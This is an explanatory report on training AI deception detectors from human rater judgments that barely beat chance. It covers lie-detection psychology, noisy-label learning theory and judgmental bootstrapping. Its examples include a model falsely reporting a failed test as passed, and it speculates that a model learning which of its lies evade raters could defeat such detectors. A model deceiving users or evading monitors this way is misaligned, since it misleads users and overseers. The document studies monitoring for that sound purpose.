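# Training deception detectors on human judgments that barely beat chance

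## What the question is and how well people detect lies

A company can build a deception detector for an AI system by having raters mark a thousand of its language model's answers to users as honest or deceptive. It then uses those marks to train a classifier, a program that gives every new answer a score for deception. This method is cheap and can cover far more text than any group of people could. Its weak point is the raters. In hundreds of psychology experiments, people have distinguished lies from truths about 54% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. A detector trained on such marks may well be more accurate than the people who supplied them, though there are serious arguments on both sides.

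### What counts as deception

Deception is an attempt to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false. A model that receives a failed test result for a piece of software and reports that the test passed may be deceiving, while a model that gives the wrong year for a treaty because its training text had the wrong year has made an error. An answer can also be deceptive without containing a false sentence. The labelling rules behind *DECOR* (2026), a method for auditing language models, cover inventing facts, omitting material risks, and using vague framing to hide a problem.

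Whether a language model can "hold" anything to be false is disputed, so researchers often define deception by behaviour. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as deceptive when it systematically misleads in the service of some objective other than giving the user an accurate picture. Its rubric excludes ordinary mistakes, as well as deceptive plans that the model considers in its reasoning and then rejects. A rater who follows a definition like this must check facts and also decide whether a misleading answer misleads by accident, which is often hard to tell from the answer alone.

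### How well people tell lies from truths

The 54% figure comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a statistical summary of earlier experiments. It covers 206 documents, the oldest from 1941, and 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, about 40 people judged 16 messages, each from a different stranger and a little under a minute long. The researchers knew which messages were lies because they had arranged for the speakers to lie or tell the truth. The judges had to decide on the spot, without training, a polygraph or a checklist.

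Across the 292 groups of judges who gave simple lie-or-truth verdicts, average accuracy was 53.98%. Group accuracy ranged from 31% to 73%, but the extreme results came from small experiments, and those from large experiments were close to the average. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021) warn against rounding the average down to chance, because people beat chance very reliably, though not by much. They also analysed one of the largest single experiments, in which 50 participants each answered eight short questions, lying in half of their answers, and then judged one another. Of the 19,348 usable judgments, 55% were correct.

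Experience does not seem to help. Bond and DePaulo compared police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other professionals with ordinary people on the same messages and found that the professionals did no better. People who read transcripts did about as well as people who heard the speakers, which is relevant to AI outputs because most are text. The 54% figure is for unaided judgment. People who use strategic interviewing, formal content analysis or a simple rule about the amount of detail can reach around 70%, according to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025).

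Judges were also better at recognizing truths than lies, correctly classifying 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Overall, they called about 57% of messages truthful. Psychologists call this tendency truth bias, and they call the resulting gap in accuracy between truths and lies the veracity effect.

Explanations of truth bias differ. Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people believe what they hear until something prompts them to consider a lie. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, puts accuracy on lies near zero when there is no such prompt. For example, volunteers in experiments almost never suspect that a fellow volunteer is a research assistant playing a part. Bond and DePaulo put more weight on manners, arguing that people are reluctant to call a statement a lie because that means calling the speaker a liar. It isn't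 obvious that either explanation applies to people who rate a chatbot's answers, since they use a form that prompts them to consider deception every time and there is no human speaker to offend.

Telling raters to be more suspicious does little to help. Levine reports that suspicion raises accuracy on lies but lowers it on truths, leaving overall accuracy about the same. Bond and DePaulo found a similar trade-off across experiments, where judges who caught more of the lies tended to recognise fewer of the truths (a correlation of −.53 between experiments).

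### Why the share of lies matters

Because people do better on truths than on lies, their measured accuracy depends on how many lies the experimenter puts in. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, gives the relation, known as the Park–Levine model:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

With Bond and DePaulo's rounded rates of 61% and 47%, the formula gives these results:

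| Share of lies | Accuracy of raters | Share of "deceptive" marks that are right | Accuracy of marking everything honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.6% | 12% | 90% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 55% | 50% |
| 90% | 48.4% | 92% | 10% |

The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the two rates stay the same as the share of lies changes, though people may grow warier where lying is common. Still, in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of lies in three experiments with a total of 568 participants. In each experiment, accuracy rose linearly with the proportion of honest messages.

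Nearly all the experiments behind the 54% used equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory and discusses the implications of that even split, along with truth bias and the veracity effect. For applying the result outside the laboratory, the separate accuracy rates for lies and truths are more useful than their average.

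The top row of the table is probably closest to an AI developer's situation. Asad and colleagues' automatic monitor flagged between 8% and 57% of answers as deceptive on two benchmarks that put models under pressure without telling them to lie, and the share in everyday use is presumably lower. If 10% of answers were deceptive, seven out of eight "deceptive" marks would fall on honest answers. A rater who marked every answer honest would be 90% accurate but would detect no deception.

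### People judging people, and people judging models

In all the experiments Bond and DePaulo collected, people judged other people, so the 54% is at best a rough guide to how well raters judge model outputs.

Researchers who label such outputs agree with one another far more often than that number might suggest. Two researchers independently labelled 100 model responses for *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deceptive behaviour in software work. They agreed on 92% of cases when judging whether the model had recognised that a task was infeasible and still given a misleading final answer, and on 90% of cases where a user had asked for help with a deception. The two specialists who labelled 600 scenarios for *DECOR* agreed on 97% of the models' responses about economics but only 78% of those about education.

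Agreement between annotators doesn't show that their labels are accurate, though, because two people fooled by the same trick will agree. These annotators were also researchers with written criteria, and the *DECOR* pair labelled the model's reasoning as well as its final response, so they had much more to go on than a stranger's face and 52 seconds of talk. A hired rater who sees only the answer is in a worse position, though how much worse is uncertain. This report uses 54% accuracy as a deliberately pessimistic starting point.

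### Labels, noise and scores

A rater's mark becomes a label when a developer trains a detector on it. A true label is set or checked independently of any rater, as when an experimenter instructs a speaker to lie. Such labels are hard to get for AI systems. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field currently lacks the examples it needs, ones that researchers can confidently call deceptive or honest.

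Raters who are right 54% of the time mislabel 46% of statements, and this share of wrong labels is called the noise rate. Because of truth bias, the noise is uneven, with raters mislabeling 53% of lies but only 39% of truths. They therefore label lies "deceptive" 47% of the time and truths "deceptive" 39% of the time. A detector that learns about deception from these labels alone has to learn it from that gap of eight percentage points.

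Accuracy, the share of cases that a detector classifies correctly, is the most familiar score, but it changes with the share of lies, as the table shows, and with the threshold the developer sets for calling something deceptive. Researchers therefore often prefer AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect, and the share of lies doesn't affect it.

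Human judges can be placed on the same AUROC scale. Bond and DePaulo found that lies and truths differ in apparent honesty by 0.24 standard deviations (the statistic d′). If apparent honesty follows a bell curve of equal width for both, that gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57. Asad and colleagues reached up to 0.89 on deception that nobody had asked for, using a method that prompts the model to estimate how likely its own answer is to be true. They scored the method against the verdicts of an automatic monitor, which agreed well with human annotators, so the 0.89 also depends on someone's judgment of what was deceptive.

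A detector that copies its raters perfectly would score 100% against new judgments from the same raters but 54% against the true labels. A developer who has only the raters' judgments can compute only the first score, so the detector may look much more accurate than it is.

### Random errors and shared errors

A 46% noise rate can come from very different kinds of mistakes, and how well the detector is likely to work depends on the kind.

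Some mistakes are random. A tired rater might skim a long answer, miss the line that reveals the lie, and mark the answer honest. Another rater has no particular reason to miss the same line. Levine, Daiku and Masip compare a single lie-or-truth judgment to an exam with one true-or-false question, which measures a student poorly and would measure better with more questions.

Other mistakes are shared, because something in the case misleads nearly everybody. Levine describes honest people who are awkward and socially unskilled, and whom judges systematically take for liars. How honest a speaker seems depends much more on the speaker than on the judge. Written answers may have similar effects. Asad and colleagues showed annotators pairs of deceptive answers, and in 78% of the comparisons the annotators said they would sooner follow the answer that the model had rated as easier to defend. They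 were choosing advice, not looking for lies, so this result only hints that a firm answer sways many readers the same way.

A majority vote among a hundred raters would almost certainly correct a mistake that one rater made because they were tired, but a large majority would still think an awkward but truthful person was lying.

### What it would mean to do better than the raters

People who say that a detector can "exceed the human ceiling" may mean quite different things. To use invented numbers, suppose a typical rater is right 54% of the time on an even mix of lies and truths, a vote among fifty raters on each case is right 62% of the time, and a detector trained on true labels would be right 85% of the time.

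A detector with 60% accuracy beats the typical rater, which makes it useful as a replacement for a single rater. But the result is modest, because the developer could have done better by paying fifty people to vote. The detector was trained on labels from many raters, so some of its advantage over any one of them may come only from averaging.

At 70% the detector beats the pooled judgment of the crowd, so averaging over the raters of each case can't fully explain its performance. It must have used something else, such as patterns across thousands of cases that no vote on a single case could use, or information learned before training on the labels.

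The detector has to reach 85% accuracy to match one trained on true labels. Below that, the raters' mistakes have made it less accurate. This is the comparison that matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for true labels, but it is also the hardest to make because it requires them. People often quote evidence for the modest claim as if it supported the ambitious one, so it helps to check which comparison a reported success is based on.

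A detector trained on people's judgments might become more accurate than the people themselves. The most direct reason to think so comes from the theory of noisy labels. If the raters' errors are random, they average out over enough labels, and the detector approaches the one that true labels would have produced. Psychologists who study judgment also report that a simple statistical model of a person's judgments often outperforms the person, because the model applies the same rule to every case. In experiments, strong language models trained on labels from weaker ones have become more accurate than the weaker models, possibly because the labels only had to draw out what the strong models had already learned. The opposing view is that a detector trained on what people mark as deceptive will learn what people believe to be deceptive, including the mistakes they share.

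## The case that random rating errors cancel out

Suppose that raters' mistakes are purely random, so that every mark has the same 46% chance of being wrong. Over many thousands of answers, the mistakes cancel out because they follow no pattern, while the small surplus of correct marks adds up. The mathematics is sound, so the dispute is about whether real raters' mistakes are random in this way.

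### Choosing a rule from unreliable labels

The argument goes back to *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988), in which Angluin and Laird imagined a customs official who wants to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, the official notes each traveller's visible attributes, such as hairstyle and nervousness, and then searches the traveller for contraband. Some searches miss a hidden stash, and others turn up contraband that a stranger has slipped into an innocent traveller's luggage. Angluin and Laird assumed that these errors are random classification noise, meaning that every traveller has the same chance of being mislabelled, independently of the others.

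The official then picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. To see why this works, take a rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers, and let p be the noise rate. The rule disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong:

disagreement rate = d(1 − p) + (1 − d)p = p + d(1 − 2p)

If a share p of the labels is wrong at random, a perfect rule disagrees with that share of them. As long as p is below one half, any error in the rule raises the share of disagreements. The rule with the fewest disagreements is therefore the most accurate, once there are enough labels to measure disagreement precisely. Diochnos (2026) points out in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that this ordering holds even when none of the candidate rules is perfect.

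### How many labels it takes

Random noise preserves the ranking of rules by accuracy but narrows the measured differences between them. At 10% noise, a perfect rule disagrees with 10% of labels and a rule that is wrong on a fifth of cases disagrees with 26%, a gap of 16 percentage points. At 46% noise, the same two rules disagree with 46% and 47.6% of labels, a gap of 1.6 points.

A developer has only a sample of labels, so every measured disagreement rate contains some chance error. With 1,000 labels, this error is typically about 1.6 percentage points, as large as the gap itself. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many labels. In general, the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2p)², where p is the noise rate. This factor is about 1.6 when p is 10% and about 156 when p is 46%.

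Angluin and Laird turned this reasoning into a sample size that is always sufficient:

labels = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2p)²)

Here N is the number of candidate rules, ε is the share of cases that the chosen rule may get wrong, and δ is the acceptable chance of ending up with a worse rule. Diochnos derives the formula from the chance that a rule's measured disagreement rate is off by half the gap, ε(1 − 2p)/2. With m labels, that chance is below 2exp(−mε²(1 − 2p)²/2) by a standard inequality. Multiplying by N covers all the candidate rules, and setting the result equal to δ gives the formula.

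Angluin and Laird's customs service wants to be right about at least 80% of travellers and to be 98% sure of getting there. If the official is choosing among 1,000 rules (an invented number), the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Noise rate | Factor 1/(1 − 2p)² | Labels that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 900 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 3,600 |
| 40% | 25 | 14,400 |
| 46% | 156 | 90,000 |
| 49% | 2,500 | 1.4 million |

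A simpler argument shows that 55 labels would be enough if they were all correct. The number of candidate rules matters much less than the noise. At a noise rate of 46%, going from a thousand rules to a million raises the requirement from 90,000 labels to about 144,000. If a detector chooses among infinitely many rules, a measure of its flexibility replaces ln N. The 90,000 figure is also conservative, since Laird later found a bound that grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

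Training on labels that are wrong 46% of the time is therefore expensive, but it may be within reach of a company that can pay for a few hundred thousand labels. Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal, though. As the last row shows, raters who are right 51% of the time would have to provide sixteen times as many labels as raters who are right 54% of the time.

The developer doesn't have to know the noise rate beforehand. If one of the candidate rules is perfect, the lowest disagreement rate among them settles at the noise rate as more labels are collected. Diochnos describes a procedure that guesses an upper limit of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16 and so on, drawing more labels each time until the data confirm the guess. For raters with a 46% noise rate, it should stop at the fourth or fifth guess. This doesn't work without a perfect rule, because a lowest disagreement rate of 47% could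 come from noisier raters or from a slightly worse rule.

### Detectors that beat the source of their labels

Being more accurate than the raters is a lower bar than being nearly perfect. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, worked out when a classifier is sure to clear it. In their setting, d numerical features describe each case, a clear margin separates the two classes, and each label is wrong with probability p, independently of the rest. A simple linear classifier trained on n labels is right more often than the labels themselves if

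n ≥ 8 ln(1/p) / (1 − 2p)² × λ²d/γ⁴

where γ measures how far apart the classes are and λ how widely the cases scatter in other directions. (The result also requires that n and d are not too small.) With 100 features, λ and γ both equal to 1, and a noise rate of 46%, the condition asks for about 97,000 labels. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, can have thousands of features. With 4,000 features the condition asks for 3.9 million labels, though the number would fall quickly if deceptive and honest answers were further apart.

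These label counts are sufficient, but a classifier may need fewer. However, Das and colleagues also proved that in their setting any method needs a number of labels proportional to d/(1 − 2p)² to reach a given accuracy. A better training method could reduce the number of labels by some constant factor, but it couldn't remove the factor of 156.

Their experiments with real images had mixed results. They randomised the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures in ten categories, until only 33% were correct. A neural network trained on these labels classified 58% of new images correctly. They then retrained it on only the images whose labels matched its predictions, and accuracy rose to 64%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, a network trained on labels that were 68% correct was less accurate than those labels, classifying 56% of new images correctly, or 59% after retraining.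 They also used 5,000 correctly labelled images to decide when to stop training and to choose other settings, which a developer who has only raters' marks couldn't do.

Alishahi, Little and Phillips (2023) ran the experiment with the noise rate closest to that of lie detection, in *Linear Distance Metric Learning with Noisy Labels*. They generated pairs of points in ten dimensions and labelled each pair "close" or "far" using a hidden way of measuring distance, which the learner had to recover. With 45% of the labels wrong, accuracy kept rising as they added data, and at 200,000 training examples the learner classified about 97% of new pairs correctly.

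This shows that a learner can recover from a noise rate of 45%, but the conditions were favourable. The data were synthetic, the hidden rule had a form that the learner could represent exactly, and the training method matched the type of noise. More importantly, Alishahi and colleagues added noise to each distance before comparing it with the cut-off, so most wrong labels fell on nearly borderline pairs, while pairs that were very close or very far apart usually kept the right label. With 10% of labels wrong, accuracy on new pairs was 98.8% with this kind of noise and 94.5% when labels were flipped at random. For lie detection, the experiment is a good model of raters who catch blatant lies but often misjudge subtle ones. If raters miss blatant lies as often as subtle ones, a detector would probably need more data than this experiment used.

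### Many raters on each case

Errors can also cancel within a single case if many raters judge it and the majority decides. If each rater independently has a 54% chance of being right on every case, the majority vote is right about 61% of the time with 11 raters, about 79% with 101, and 95% with about 420.

Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, showed that the number of votes needed to guarantee a correct majority also grows as 1/(1 − 2p)². They compared two ways of spending a labeling budget. One is to have a crowd vote on each case until the labels are almost certainly right, and then train on those labels. The other is to collect a single vote on each of far more cases and train on the noisy labels directly. Their bounds for the two are nearly the same, but slightly favor single votes. Instead of collecting 421 votes on each of 100 statements,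 a developer could collect one vote on each of 42,100 statements, and training would pool the votes on similar statements.

Voting can still help identify the best raters. Heinecke and Reyzin suggest having a crowd vote on a small set of cases, checking each rater against the results, and giving the main job to the raters who do best. If some raters were right 60% of the time, their factor would be 25 instead of 156, so one of their ratings would be worth about six ordinary ones. The votes on each case must come from different people because, in Heinecke and Reyzin's model, a rater who sees the same case twice gives the same answer.

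### Truth bias breaks the majority vote

Truth bias makes raters misjudge lies more often than truths, whereas the argument so far has assumed equal error rates. In Bond and DePaulo's figures, raters are wrong about 53% of lies and 39% of truths. Label noise is class-conditional when the error rate depends only on whether the statement is a lie or a truth.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a formula for what a detector learns from labels like these. If a statement with certain features has a true chance q of being a lie, the chance that a rater marks it as one is

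0.47q + 0.39(1 − q) = 0.39 + 0.08q

The predicted chance of a "lie" label runs from 39% for a statement that is certainly truthful to 47% for one that is certainly a lie. A detector usually marks a statement as a lie when this chance is above 50%. Even with perfect features and unlimited data, such a detector would mark every statement truthful and score 50% on an even mix of lies and truths.

A majority vote fails in the same way, since on a typical lie only 47% of raters vote "lie". The table gives the accuracy of a panel on an even mix of lies and truths when its raters judge independently:

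| Raters per statement | No truth bias, majority decides | Truth bias, majority decides | Truth bias, "lie" if over 43% say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 101 | 79% | 63% | 79% |
| 421 | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| 1,001 | 99% | 51% | 99% |

When raters have a truth bias, enlarging the panel raises overall accuracy at first and then lowers it. A panel of 101 correctly identifies 99% of truths and 27% of lies. A panel of 1,001 recognises almost no lies, because chance rarely pushes the share of "lie" votes above one half in a panel that large.

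The last column shows that the votes still carry information despite truth bias. Lies draw 47% "lie" votes and truths draw 39%, so a cut-off halfway between, at 43%, separates them about as well as a simple majority would without truth bias. The same cut-off corrects the trained detector. Menon and his co-authors require only that the two error rates add up to less than 100%, and here they add up to 92% (53% for lies and 39% for truths). The eight-point margin equals 1 − 2p at a noise rate of 46%, so truth bias makes the labels harder to use correctly but not much less informative.

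### Finding the cut-off without true labels

A developer can find a suitable cut-off by counting the share of statements that raters marked as lies. A statement whose predicted chance of a "lie" mark is above that share is more likely than average to be a lie. This cut-off gives the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on truths. When half the statements are lies, raters mark 43% as lies, so the cut-off is 43%. If only 10% of the statements were lies, the cut-off would be 39.8%.

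Maximizing overall accuracy, rather than balanced accuracy, requires knowing the raters' two error rates, which can also be estimated from the noisy data. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and others, 2015) showed how to do this using the predictions of a model trained on the noisy labels. If some statements are unmistakable truths and others unmistakable lies, the lowest predicted chance of a "lie" rating will be about 39%, the rate at which raters call truths lies, and the highest will be about 47%, the rate at which they correctly identify lies. That range is only eight points wide, so the predictions have to be accurate to within a point or two.

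AUROC needs no correction because it depends only on how a detector ranks statements. The predicted chance of a "lie" mark is 0.39 + 0.08q, where q is the chance that the statement is a lie. This rises with q, so both rank statements in the same order. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) treats the problem as telling apart two contaminated sets. When half of all statements are lies, the set that raters marked as lies contains 55% lies and the set they marked as truths contains 46%. As long as the first share is larger, the detector that best separates the two sets also best separates lies from truths.

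Random rating errors do lower detectors' scores. A perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.54 when measured against individual raters' marks, and one whose true AUROC is 0.80 would score about 0.52. A developer could easily mistake an excellent detector for a useless one. But the better detector would still score higher, given enough labels to tell 0.54 from 0.52.

Plain accuracy does not have this property. On an even mix of truths and lies, a perfect detector would agree with 54% of the raters' marks, while a detector that marked everything truthful would agree with 57%. Choosing the detector with the fewest disagreements, as in Angluin and Laird, would therefore select the useless one. Truth bias is a serious problem only for a developer who doesn't know about it.

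### When some cases are harder than others

Truth bias is easy to correct because it affects all lies alike and all truths alike. But raters surely find some lies more obvious than others. A common model called bounded noise, or Massart noise, allows for this by letting each case have its own error rate, up to a fixed limit below one half.

Unlimited data can still overcome this kind of noise. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, argue this for decision trees, which sort cases into groups by their features and label each group by majority. If a group contains only lies, and raters are more likely right than wrong about each one, then most of the labels will be right in a large enough group, however much the error rate varies from lie to lie.

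Menon and his co-authors proved a more general version for cases where the error rate is the same whether the statement is a lie or a truth. A flexible detector that becomes the best possible predictor of the noisy labels also becomes the best possible predictor of the true ones. However, if the error rate can be as high as 46%, each percentage point by which the detector falls short on the noisy labels can mean up to 12.5 points on the true ones, and up to 50 points if the error rate can reach 49%.

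Rating errors can distort AUROC when raters misjudge some statements more often than others. Suppose one statement is 90% likely to be a lie but raters misjudge it 45% of the time, and another is 70% likely to be a lie but raters misjudge it only 10% of the time. The chance of a "lie" mark is 54% for the first and 66% for the second, so a detector trained on these marks ranks them in the wrong order. Menon and his co-authors showed that the ranking survives if raters err most on the most ambiguous cases and the difference between the error rates for lies and truths meets a technical condition. That seems a reasonable description of raters making an honest effort, but it fits deception less well, because a skilled liar may produce something that is plainly a lie on the facts and still convinces most readers.

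One test of the favourable pattern, in which label errors are most frequent near the boundary between two classes, used handwritten digits. With about 45% of labels wrong, a standard linear method told sixes from sevens with 69% accuracy, and Isotron, an algorithm suited to this kind of noise, reached 81%. On zeros and nines from a different collection, with 44% of labels wrong, the two methods reached 62% and 65%. All four results were more accurate than the labels, but far below the over 99% that both methods reached when almost all the labels were right.

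Finding the best rule can also take too much computation, even when the labels contain enough information. Angluin and Laird showed that searching for the rule with the fewest disagreements is intractable for some simple families of rules. The problem is worse under bounded noise. Much of the theory concerns linear rules, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off. Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) report in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that the best known efficient algorithms guarantee only an error rate just above the noise limit, where error means disagreement with the noisy labels. Nasser and Tiegel (2022) proved in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can guarantee an error below the limit, even when the great majority of labels are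 correct. Statistical-query algorithms are a broad class that learn from averages over the data rather than from individual examples.

Suppose that raters' error rates vary from case to case, average 46% and never exceed 49%. The best linear rule might disagree with only 46% of the marks, but the best guarantee for an efficient algorithm of this kind is 49% disagreement, one point better than tossing a coin. This limit applies to the worst possible arrangement of cases and errors, and nobody has shown that raters' judgments of lies are arranged anything like that. Developers often train useful classifiers without a guarantee. The hardness results do rule out a general guarantee that more labels and an efficient algorithm will be enough whenever raters are right more often than wrong on every case.

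Menon and his co-authors cite Long and Servedio's result that even purely random noise can leave linear classifiers trained with many standard loss functions no better than guessing. Using a more flexible classifier or a different loss function avoids the problem, so it is a reason to train carefully but only a weak objection to the overall argument.

### When most raters are wrong

All these results require raters to be right more often than wrong, either on every case or after a correction that applies equally to all cases, as with truth bias. Angluin and Laird note that labels contain no information when the error rate is exactly one half. Above one half, the labels are informative again, but they point to the opposite rule.

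An average noise rate of 46% doesn't show that every case is on the right side of one half. Very different patterns of error have the same average. Ignoring truth bias, suppose that a detector has unlimited labels and can tell the different kinds of case apart by their features:

| How often raters are wrong | Average noise rate | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 46% on every case | 46% | 100% |
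| 40% on four-fifths of cases, 70% on the rest | 46% | 80% |
| Never on 54% of cases, always on the rest | 46% | 54% |
| Never on 10% of cases, 51.1% on the rest | 46% | 10% |

The detector learns to give the majority's answer on each kind of case, so its accuracy is the share of cases where most raters are right. In the second row it is still much more accurate than its raters, but in the third it only matches them. The last row is an extreme, made-up case, but it shows that training can turn a slight tendency to err into a consistent one and leave the detector far less accurate than its raters. Reversing its verdicts would make it 90% accurate, but no one could tell from the ratings that they should be reversed.

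An adversary could create cases like these on purpose. Diochnos shows that an adversary does not raise the number of labels a learner needs if it can only reverse labels, and only on a random selection of fewer than half the cases. But if the adversary can also choose which cases to present, it can stop any learner from telling apart two rules that differ only on a rare type of case. It does this by supplying that type with the wrong label until wrong labels are as common as right ones. A learner can get its error below ε against this strategy only if the noise rate stays below ε/(1 + ε), which is about 17% for a detector that may be wrong on a fifth of cases. A language model that had learned which of its lies get past raters would arguably resemble this adversary more than a source of random errors.

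## The case that a model of the rater outperforms the rater

A formula fitted to a person's past judgments may outperform that person, because it can keep what the person knows and lose the day-to-day inconsistency. Psychologists who study judgment call this judgmental bootstrapping. A detector trained on raters' judgments is such a formula, though usually a far more complicated one, so it may beat its raters for the same reason.

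### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik described judgment as inferring something hidden from imperfect cues. In lie detection, the hidden fact is whether the speaker is lying, and the cues are things like hesitation or a lack of detail. A cue's correlation with lying can differ from its correlation with the rater's verdict. In the data compiled in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011), the amount of detail in a statement correlates −.20 with lying and −.37 with being judged a lie. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.) Raters are right to suspect vague stories, but detail correlates more strongly with their verdicts than with actual lying.

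To apply the lens model, a researcher fits two linear formulas to the same cues. Each multiplies every cue by a weight and adds up the results, but one predicts who is lying and the other predicts the rater's verdicts. The rater's accuracy r, meaning the correlation between verdicts and truth, is then

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- Re is the correlation between the truth and the formula that predicts it, so it measures how well the cues reveal lying.
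- Rs is the correlation between the rater's verdicts and the formula that predicts them. It measures how consistently the rater uses the cues.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the rater gives the cues roughly the right relative weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the rater notices something useful that the formulas miss, such as an unmeasured cue or a telling combination of cues.

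When C is zero, accuracy is the product of the other three terms, so even a perfectly consistent rater with ideal weights could do no better than Re.

### Why the model can win

Suppose that the formula fitted to the rater's verdicts takes over the rater's job. Its verdicts follow from the cues exactly, so Rs becomes 1 and the second half of the equation disappears. The cues and the weights are the same as before, which leaves

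accuracy of the model = G × Re

Subtracting the rater's accuracy gives the gain from using the model:

gain = G × Re × (1 − Rs) − C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Consistency makes the model more accurate, but the model loses whatever the rater knew that a weighted sum of the cues can't express. If C is zero, the model's accuracy is r/Rs, so a model of any inconsistent rater who beats chance will be more accurate than the rater. For example, a rater with an accuracy of .20 and a consistency of .50 would yield a model with an accuracy of .40. Fitting the model takes no true labels, which makes the idea attractive for deception. But if the rater's accuracy is zero, the model's will be too, and if the rater is wrong more often than right, the model will be wrong even more often.

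### Goldberg's clinicians

The derivation comes from *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), which tested it on the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. They had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using only scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Each psychologist rated 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics on an 11-step scale. Clinicians at the time believed that the questionnaire's scales had to be read in combination, which should have put a weighted sum at a disadvantage.

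Goldberg fitted a linear formula to predict each clinician's ratings from 11 scale scores, then compared the clinician's ratings and the formula's predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses.

| Source of the judgment | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | .28 |
| Model of the typical clinician | .31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians | .35 |
| Model of that average | .33 |
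| Most accurate clinician | .39 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | .43 |
| Best linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses | .46 |

The typical clinician's model outperformed the clinician in five of the seven groups of patients. It also did so when Goldberg built the models on a small set of cases and compared them with the clinicians on new ones.

The gain is only .03 because two larger effects partly cancelled. With G at .68, Re at .46 and Rs at .77, the linear part of the equation gives the typical clinician an accuracy of .24. Perfect consistency would raise this to .31. But the clinicians also knew something that the formula left out (C was .08), which raised their actual accuracy to .28.

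When judgments are pooled, the comparison no longer favors the model. Averaging 29 clinicians cancelled out much of their inconsistency, which raised Rs from .77 to .89 and left the model less to improve. C also rose, to .13, so the model discarded more valid information. The average did at least as well as its own model in four of the seven groups.

A developer who trains a detector on marks from many raters is modelling their pooled judgment, so the relevant comparison is between Goldberg's model of the pool, at .33, and the pool itself, at .35. The model beats the typical rater but falls just short of the pool and well below a formula trained on true labels. Goldberg suggested using such a model where it would be too expensive to have every clinician read every case, and a company with millions of chatbot answers faces the same problem with its raters.

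### Do people look for the wrong cues?

A model trained on people's judgments can detect lies better than they do if their errors come from inconsistency, but it will also learn any wrong cues they rely on.

Surveys suggest that people rely on the wrong cues. In 51 of 58 countries, the most commonly named sign of lying involved the speaker's gaze, but averted eyes are not a valid sign of lying. Hartwig and Bond suspected that people might not know how they reach their verdicts, and tested this in four meta-analyses.

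One analysis examined what sways people's verdicts, using 66 cues and 153 groups of speakers. Eye contact had a correlation of only −.15 with being judged a liar, compared with .59 for seeming incompetent and .49 for seeming ambivalent. People also disbelieved stories that sounded implausible. Raters' marks may therefore contain better information about deception than their explanations of those marks, which is a reason to train on the marks rather than on rules that raters write down.

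Hartwig and Bond then compared how strongly each of 57 cues was related to verdicts and to actual lying. Cues that were better signs of lying also tended to influence verdicts more, with a correlation of .59. The average cue was nearly three times as strongly related to verdicts (.25) as to lying (.09). However, they found no reliable cue that people interpreted in the wrong direction. When they repeated the comparison within 25 groups of speakers for whom the same study had measured both relations, the correlation rose to .72.

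The last meta-analysis dealt with several cues at once. Formulas combining two or more cues predicted lying with an average correlation of .36, across 59 groups of speakers. Similar formulas predicted verdicts with a correlation of .63, across 30 groups. Hartwig and Bond took the accuracy of human judges, .21, from Bond and DePaulo's review. Assuming that C was zero, they solved for G and got

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

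A match of .93 would mean that people weigh the cues almost perfectly and err mainly because the cues are weak. For comparison, Hartwig and Bond use 249 studies of other kinds of judgment, in which cues predicted the outcome with an average correlation of .80 and people's accuracy averaged .56. Weak cues would also explain why training people to spot liars has helped so little. In one experiment, training in made-up cues helped slightly, as did training in real ones.

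### What these numbers imply for a detector

Hartwig and Bond's figures imply that a model of the rater would score about .33 (G × Re = .93 × .36), though they didn't calculate this. That is well above the raters' .21 and close to the limit of .36, which a linear formula trained on true labels would reach with the same cues.

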